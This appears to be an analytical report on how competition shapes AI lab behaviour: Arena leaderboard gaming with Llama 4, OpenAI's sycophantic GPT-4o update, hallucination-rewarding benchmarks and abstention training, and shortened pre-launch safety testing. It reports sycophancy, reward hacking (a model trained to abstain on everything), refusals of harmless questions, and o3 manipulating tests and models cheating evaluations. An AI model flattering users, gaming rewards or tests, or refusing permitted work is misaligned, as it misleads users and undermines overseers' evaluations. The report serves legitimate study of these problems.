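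Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the auditors work for Cohere, which competes with the labs they criticise. Arena earns its revenue by selling detailed evaluations to labs and other companies. That business was bringing in $30 million a year by December 2025 and more than three times as much by June 2026.

First place in a public ranking can change within days. On 14 November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took the lead on Arena. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead the next day. Google must have had the second model ready, and it may have timed the release to answer OpenAI, though the dates do not prove this. The sequence suggests that labs keep several candidates in testing and use the ranking to decide when to release them.

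### Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) opened by reporting that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models, scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it in second place. Meta released a different version for download, and testers soon noticed that it performed worse.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when Arena statistically adjusted the scores for length and formatting. The downloadable version, tested separately, ranked 32nd on 12 April.

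Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the models' uneven quality to outside services that were still setting them up.

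Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to found his own company and may have had reasons to criticise Meta. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. The evidence is therefore strong that Meta advertised a score its released model could not reach, but the rumour about test questions remains unproven.

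Competition is a plausible motive. Meta's announcement compared Llama 4 with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the company's 27 private variants show how much effort it put into its Arena ranking. But this evidence is indirect, and a company with no close rival might also exaggerate how good its product is.

Meta gained little from the high score. Within days, anyone could download the model and see the difference, and reviewers widely dismissed Llama 4 as a failure. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a reorganised AI division.

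Arena then tightened its rules. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tests before launch is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it is retested. Developers can still test many variants and release the best one, but if they test more than ten at once, Arena said it would mark the score as provisional until the released model collects 2,000 new votes.

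Arena's votes in April 2025 also did not match what paying customers wanted. Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Arena, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned most of OpenRouter's revenue earlier that year. OpenRouter's customers mostly use models for programming, while Arena's visitors ask about many other things. Anthropic evidently did not need to please Arena's voters to win those customers, so not every lab has to train for a popular ranking.

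### Training a model on users' approval

A lab can also train on its own customers' votes. ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI started using those ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, which had powered ChatGPT since May 2024. The resulting model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

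In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data, among other things. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial by itself, but it thinks that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users) in check.

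An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when approval counts for one third. From a starting weight of zero, two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately but cause flattery when combined.

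OpenAI's tests before launch did not reveal the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process included no test for it.

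OpenAI's test results were good, but its testers had doubts. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it measured users' approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, much like the signal that had helped cause the problem. A model trained to win approval is likely to pass such a test whether or not its advice is good.

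The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and give more weight to expert testers. It also promised that behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. OpenAI also said it would offer an optional early trial of some updates and announce even subtle changes to its models.

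OpenAI's account does not mention a rival or a deadline. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users who can easily switch to Claude or Gemini give a lab more reason to watch that feedback, but a monopolist would also want to know whether its users were satisfied. The episode is therefore weak evidence that competition caused the problem, though it is good evidence that training on approval can make a model worse.

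### One right answer and sixteen in a row

Most tests report how often a model gets a question right on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that such scores show the best a model can do, but not how often it fails at something it can normally manage. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests one skill with different names, wording or images.

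Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right sixteen times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
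| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row to the same question. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it sixteen in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

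GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when scored on consistency. Opus trails partly because it refuses to answer some harmless questions, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score to 67.4%. For a company that wants to automate a task without checking each result, the consistency score is more useful than the single-try score.

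The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of models had failed it at least once. The human comparison is also incomplete, because nobody asked the participants to repeat the exercise. They tried one question from each group and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. A person who made mistakes at random at that rate would get sixteen in a row right only about one time in five.

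Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helps much more with text than with images. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but on vision questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Longer reasoning uses more compute, so a lab that competes on price has a reason to limit it. A test of whether a model can ever solve a problem would barely show the difference in consistency.

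Labs have nevertheless been improving consistency. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the measure and its successor scored 73.7%, while OpenAI's flagship rose from 83.4% with GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These models came out before Google published the exam, so their developers were not trying to raise their place in its ranking. Customers' demand for reliable agents is one likely reason, though better training in general could also explain the improvement.

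### What rankings do well

A public ranking lets a small developer show that its model is good without a sales force or a famous name. Arena's voters compare two answers without seeing which models wrote them, so an unknown start-up can beat Google on merit. Singh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from February 2025 that Arena had drawn attention to DeepSeek before the company became famous. Rankings also help buyers narrow dozens of models, with little effort, to a few that they can test on their own work.

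Votes on new questions are also harder to prepare for than a fixed test, though some preparation is possible because questions repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Arena also helped expose the problem with Llama 4 by publishing the votes and ranking the downloadable version within a week of the launch.

Arena's critics want to fix it. Singh and colleagues ask Arena to publish the score of every variant that a lab tests, limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time, and retire open and closed models at equal rates. Google has put Humanity's First Exam on a public leaderboard and kept 432 of its 544 questions private so that labs cannot train on them. If buyers follow the results, labs will have a commercial reason to compete on consistency as well as on their best results.

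## Why confident guessing persists and what grounding costs

Most public tests give a model no credit for answering "I don't know." In May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a member of their team, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes a model invent facts it had no way to learn, and that the tests labs use afterwards reward this behavior.

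### Facts that a model cannot learn

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are falsehoods picked at random. A language model can do the sorting if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that

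rate of false statements ≥ 2 × m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, V is the number of plausible valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

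To see where the 2 comes from, suppose a model gives 30% of the valid text too little probability to pass the cut-off. Valid text is half of the sorting task, so m is 15%. If the model is well calibrated, the statements below the cut-off together get 30% of its total probability. Falsehoods vastly outnumber valid statements there, so they get nearly all of that 30%, which is twice m.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a well-calibrated model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with the others, and m is one half. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers must be false. The actual figure, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

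Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common the facts missing from a training text are, using the facts that appear in it exactly once. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text hasn't given. A base model trained on that text and asked about birthdays in the same proportions should therefore invent a date about 20% of the time, even if it has memorised everything it read. It should rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly in training text.

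The 20% figure is a rule of thumb. The theorem's correction terms reduce the guaranteed rate to 7.7% with a million training examples and to 18% with 100 million.

Labs can remove some other errors with better models. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it reads tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, a source of error that the proof doesn't cover.

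The proof covers only base models. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model some way towards that behaviour, so the proof does not explain why finished products still guess.

### When guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore raises its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, might score an abstention below an answer that contained false statements.

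Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

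Some school examinations have penalised errors for decades. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that testers also state the penalty in the question. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the load limit of a lift, and a model cannot adjust to the stakes unless someone tells it what they are.

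OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns show the formula's results for the paper's figures, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
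| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A program that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy than the newer one but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put the newer model ahead. When both models were told that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, the newer one was more accurate, so o4-mini's lead did not come from knowing more.

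Older models show the same pattern. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth when each error lost a point, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which tried to answer only a quarter of the questions. Under that scoring, a program that never answered would have beaten all eight. But SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and such a program would do badly on the questions most people ask.

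Most of Kalai's team worked at OpenAI, which stood to gain from a scoring rule that favoured its newer model, but this doesn't affect their algebra. While facing several close rivals, OpenAI had already released a model that scored slightly lower on accuracy because it abstained more.

### What the remedies cost

Retrieval gives a model facts it never learned. A search program finds relevant passages on the web or in a company's files and adds them to the model's input. When Anthropic introduced web search for software developers in May 2025, it charged $10 per thousand searches. Its mid-sized model then cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so a 300-token answer cost 0.45 cents to write. One search that returned 5,000 tokens would add 2.5 cents, making the answer more than six times as expensive. The user also has to wait for the search.

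Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. A model can also misread what it finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that draw on large collections of real cases, and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Access to the right documents was not enough to prevent these errors, though current models would probably make fewer of them.

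Citation checking deals with that fault. A second model compares each claim in a draft with the passage it cites, and removes or rewrites any claim the passage does not support. If an answer makes ten claims and each passage is 500 tokens long, the checker reads another 5,000 tokens, which adds 1.5 cents at the prices above. Chatbots normally display an answer as they write it, but a lab that checks the whole answer first has to keep the user waiting until the check is finished. The check also cannot catch an error in the source itself.

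#### Asking twice

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again. The main experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this to detect guesses. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The paper reports average scores with and without a penalty, so the shares of wrong and missing answers can be calculated by subtraction.

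| Model | Right, one try | Wrong, one try | No answer, one try | Right, checked | Wrong, checked | No answer, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

With the check, GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it lost, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided 19 for every 10. The check is therefore worth using if a wrong answer is at least about half as bad as a right answer is good. But it lowers accuracy for all four models, so a lab that advertises accuracy has a reason not to use it. It also takes three runs instead of one.

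Telling the models the scoring rule removed that conflict. When the instructions said to guess regardless, the model chose the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they were still answering when they should have abstained.

#### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

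A lab can also change the reward in reinforcement learning. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave two small models four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" scored r. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2.

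| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / no answer | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61% / 39% / 0% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60% / 33% / 7% | 46% / 46% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% / 27% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48% / 10% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Before this training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% incorrectly. At the highest reward, it lost almost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, which was a worse tradeoff than asking the larger models twice.

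Granite stopped answering altogether, which raised its score. Silence earned 0.3 points a question, while its usual answers, right less than half the time, averaged slightly below zero. It would have scored higher by answering only the questions it was likely to get right, but it did not learn to pick them out. A lab that sets the reward for silence too high for a weak model may therefore make the model useless by training it not to answer.

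On mathematics problems without answer choices, Granite initially almost never output "I don't know", so the reward had almost nothing to strengthen. Jha and colleagues therefore first gave it demonstrations in which 30% of the answers were abstentions. Its wrong answers then fell from about 50% to 26%, and its right answers from about 50% to 35%. They used only about 100 test questions, so small differences in these figures mean little.

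#### Using what the model already represents

Models that abstain when unsure would withhold fewer right answers if a lab could tell more exactly when a model is guessing. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of guessing inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the model's leaning towards starting an answer with its leaning towards starting a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

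In these models, some components in the earlier layers favor answering, and later components counteract them, often too weakly. A small add-on program that reads those components, about 5% of the total in the typical model, chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did by itself. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The program needs hardly any extra computing, but a lab has to train it on questions it already knows to be answerable or unanswerable. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with a missing passage, so their program may work less well when the model never learned a fact, such as someone's birthday.

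A model could also state how confident it is and let the user decide whether to act on the answer. A pharmacist might want 99% confidence before acting on a dose, while someone settling a bet might accept 60%. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that always claims 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time. In risky uses, it is less safe than a model that claims 50% confidence and is right half the time, because users of the second model know to check its answers.

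### Would users leave a chatbot that admits ignorance?

Wei Xing, a machine learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (The Conversation, September 2025) that people used to confident answers would soon abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He added that estimating confidence takes extra computing, which a service with millions of users can hardly afford. In his view, the extra cost makes sense where mistakes are expensive, as in medicine or chip design, but consumer products set the industry's priorities.

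The 30% is probably far too high. Xing derived it from Kalai's analysis, but the 20% in that paper comes from an invented example about birthdays, not from data on what people ask. OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT use, also from September 2025, classed about a quarter of messages as requests for information. Most of the others asked for practical advice or help with writing, where "I don't know" is rarely the right reply. If ChatGPT declined 30% of the requests for information, it would decline about 7% of all messages, and a web search could answer many of those.

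OpenAI has also run something close to Xing's experiment. In August 2025 it replaced ChatGPT's older models with the GPT-5 family, whose smaller reasoning model declined to answer over half of the SimpleQA questions. Many users protested, but mainly because they missed the warmth of GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon brought back for subscribers. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million that month to 800 million in October. This is weak evidence that a lab can train a model to abstain more without losing customers, because ChatGPT can search the web and most users would rarely have seen it decline to answer.

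One experiment supports part of Xing's case. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine said "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but answered more questions correctly. A lab that measures only users' approval would count the phrase as a failure, much as flattery counted as a success in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o. But the participants had no other product to use, so the experiment cannot show that they would have switched.

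Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people chose week after week between a chatbot that guesses and one that abstains. Such a trial would also have to record what people did when they left the one that abstains. If they switched to a chatbot that guesses more, developers of more honest models would be losing users to competitors. If they just stopped asking chatbots, even a monopolist would lose usage and so have the same reason to let its model guess.

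#### Business customers

Some firms want reliability. LexisNexis advertised its legal tool as giving hallucination-free citations, presumably because lawyers care about reliability. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, helped Artificial Analysis, the publisher of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, build a legal test in which work containing a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

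It is harder to show that firms pay extra for reliability. Anthropic depends more on business customers than any other lab, yet its Claude Opus 5 answers more often when unsure than its predecessor did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, this raised the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by 14 points to 50%. Its overall score on the same test rose by 7 points. Many of Anthropic's customers use its models for programming, where failed tests expose a bad guess within minutes, so they may mind guesses less than a law firm would. No published figures separate what customers pay for reliability from what they pay for general ability.

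### Error rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half the questions it did not get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

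The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in late 2025, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy shows that it answers about 12% of questions wrong. The remaining 9% don't get a full answer, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrong. But Carbon's net score cannot be higher than the 64 in third place, so it must be right on at most about 65% of questions and leave about a third or more without a full answer.

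Whether Claude or Gemini is better depends on how harmful an error is. With a penalty of 9 points per error, which suits someone who wants answers only when confidence is above 90%, Claude would score 79 − 108 = −29, less than the zero it would get for answering nothing. Gemini would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Claude might abstain more if the question included the penalty, but the questions in this test do not.

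A low hallucination rate alone is easy to achieve. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone, has the next lowest rate at 8%. OpenAI had predicted something like this, noting that a model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little has to estimate whether its answers are right.

Labs have improved their models in different ways. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model ranked first overall, with a hallucination rate 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. Anthropic improved mainly by expanding its models' knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record net score in June to its accuracy, not to fewer hallucinations.

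#### Changes in scoring

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best-known independent index, has changed its rules in the direction Kalai's team wanted. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 dropped three tests that counted right answers, one each in general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and added AA-Omniscience and other tests. The current version gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight and the absence of hallucination another 5%.

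Under those weights, a model that never answered would get 5 of the 15 points, while one that always answered and was right 40% of the time would get 4, so guessing no longer always raises the score. But the rule can lower a strong model's score when it improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 turned abstentions on 1% of the questions into right answers, its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would take slightly more off its index score than the extra right answers added. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this.

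Most other tests, including the exam of hard academic questions that makes up another 10% of the same index, still count only right answers. Google runs a public factuality ranking that shows how often models hedge as well as how often they are right. OpenAI has said since the GPT-4o episode that hallucination can block a launch. Labs do not publish the scores they use to choose between candidate models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those scores have changed too.

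Ravikumar thinks a full solution requires benchmark reform, but concedes that labs have already reduced guessing through post-training without it. The past year's experience tends to support that concession. Google's largest reduction came within about three months of a test that measured guessing, but OpenAI's abstaining model came before that test existed.

### How much of the guessing is due to rivals

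Models lack some facts for statistical reasons, and no lab can completely train that ignorance away. But labs largely choose whether a model guesses when it doesn't know. Asking each SimpleQA question twice and withholding answers that differed removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. OpenAI's newer small model also gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than the older one. So on hard factual questions, labs could have prevented roughly two thirds of the false answers from models that rarely abstained, if they had accepted more refusals and fewer right answers. The remaining third are harder to prevent because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

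Competition probably explains only part of a lab's choice to let its models guess. Academics designed most of the tests that reward guessing, several of them before ChatGPT started the commercial race, and they copied the way ordinary exams are marked. A monopolist would also want to save the cost of searches and second answers. Google and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, but their hallucination rates, 4% and about 57%, are near opposite ends of the range, so competition evidently leaves labs free to choose either approach.

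Competition can still put a cautious lab at a disadvantage when its rivals advertise accuracy. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 guess more often during a close race with OpenAI, and that timing is consistent with competitive pressure. But the change also raised the model's net score, which Anthropic would have wanted even without rivals, and no internal document made public shows any lab choosing a model that guesses because a competitor's did.

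## Testing time and the decision to launch or hold back

The weeks between finishing a model and releasing it are a lab's last chance to test whether the model guesses, flatters users or has more dangerous faults. The lab also loses customers during those weeks, so if it has close rivals, it has a reason to shorten them. Outsiders know a fair amount about what the testing involves, but much less about how long it takes.

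### From a finished model to a release

OpenAI's staff measure what a new model can do and write two reports. The capabilities report assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in a field such as hacking, and the safeguards report covers the protections against that danger. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. The leaders who make this decision are also responsible for the company's revenue.

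OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse as the model works), and limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. Red-teamers, who can be people or models, then try to defeat each layer.

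Outside evaluators check some of the results. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. After testing, a lab publishes a system card, usually on launch day.

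Much of the work before a launch can happen at the same time. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), so they can start testing before the model is finished. Staff can draft the system card while tests are running, and automated tests can run on thousands of chips at once. Other steps are hard to speed up. A test that gives an agent a day-long task takes a day to run, and volunteers who try out a model's laboratory advice may need weeks. People also need time to come across faults that nobody thought to test for.

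Suppose a developer facing a launch deadline needs 3 days for automated tests, 15 for outside evaluation, 10 for trying to break the safeguards and 2 for a final review. These steps take 30 days one after another, or 17 if the first three run at the same time. In the 17-day schedule, making the automated tests ten times faster saves no time, because the outside evaluation still takes 15 days.

Suppose a tester finds a serious fault on day 12 and the lab needs five days of retraining to repair it. The lab can launch on day 22 if it repeats only the automated tests, or on day 34 if it also repeats the outside evaluation. If it has promised to launch on day 22, it has to assume that the outside evaluators' findings still hold for the repaired model.

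### How long testing has taken

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned with its intentions. That time included improving the model as well as testing it. Some of the public used an early version of GPT-4 before the official release, through Microsoft's new Bing, which opened to its first users on 7 February.

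OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had fitted a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One anonymous source said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week and said that this was enough time, but not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

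It is therefore fairly well established that those tests took a single week, but according to the system card, more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked with versions of GPT-4o since early March. OpenAI did not publish that card until August, three months after the launch. The forum post *GPT-4o System Card* mentions its author's earlier complaint that the company had withheld the evaluations. The evidence that Google's conference determined the launch date is mostly the timing, though lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI moved the launch earlier to beat Google.

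In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had previously taken months, and that some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could have missed them.

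METR made a similar complaint under its own name. It had about three weeks to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's view that o3 would probably have scored higher if testers had had more time to draw out its abilities. METR also caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. METR's account is the best evidence on o3's testing because it describes METR's own work, but it doesn't cover other outside evaluators or OpenAI's internal testing.

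OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety and told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Critics had also objected that testers were getting unfinished versions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for launch. The point about automation is reasonable, since a program can ask a model 10,000 questions overnight and a company that releases models often can reuse the program. But automation speeds up only the steps it covers, and METR's complaint was about time to explore what the model could do.

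Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. The first safety report appeared about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a full report was not yet due because it considered the release experimental. During those three weeks, nobody outside the company could check whether it had tested the model for long enough, though the delay in reporting doesn't show that the testing was too short.

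Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Axios did not name the testers who described the shorter windows. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Evaluators may therefore be reluctant to complain openly, and the published complaints may understate the problem.

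More testing time would not solve every problem. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some cheat. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require secret software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. A small evaluator could not afford these even with two extra weeks, though a rich lab could.

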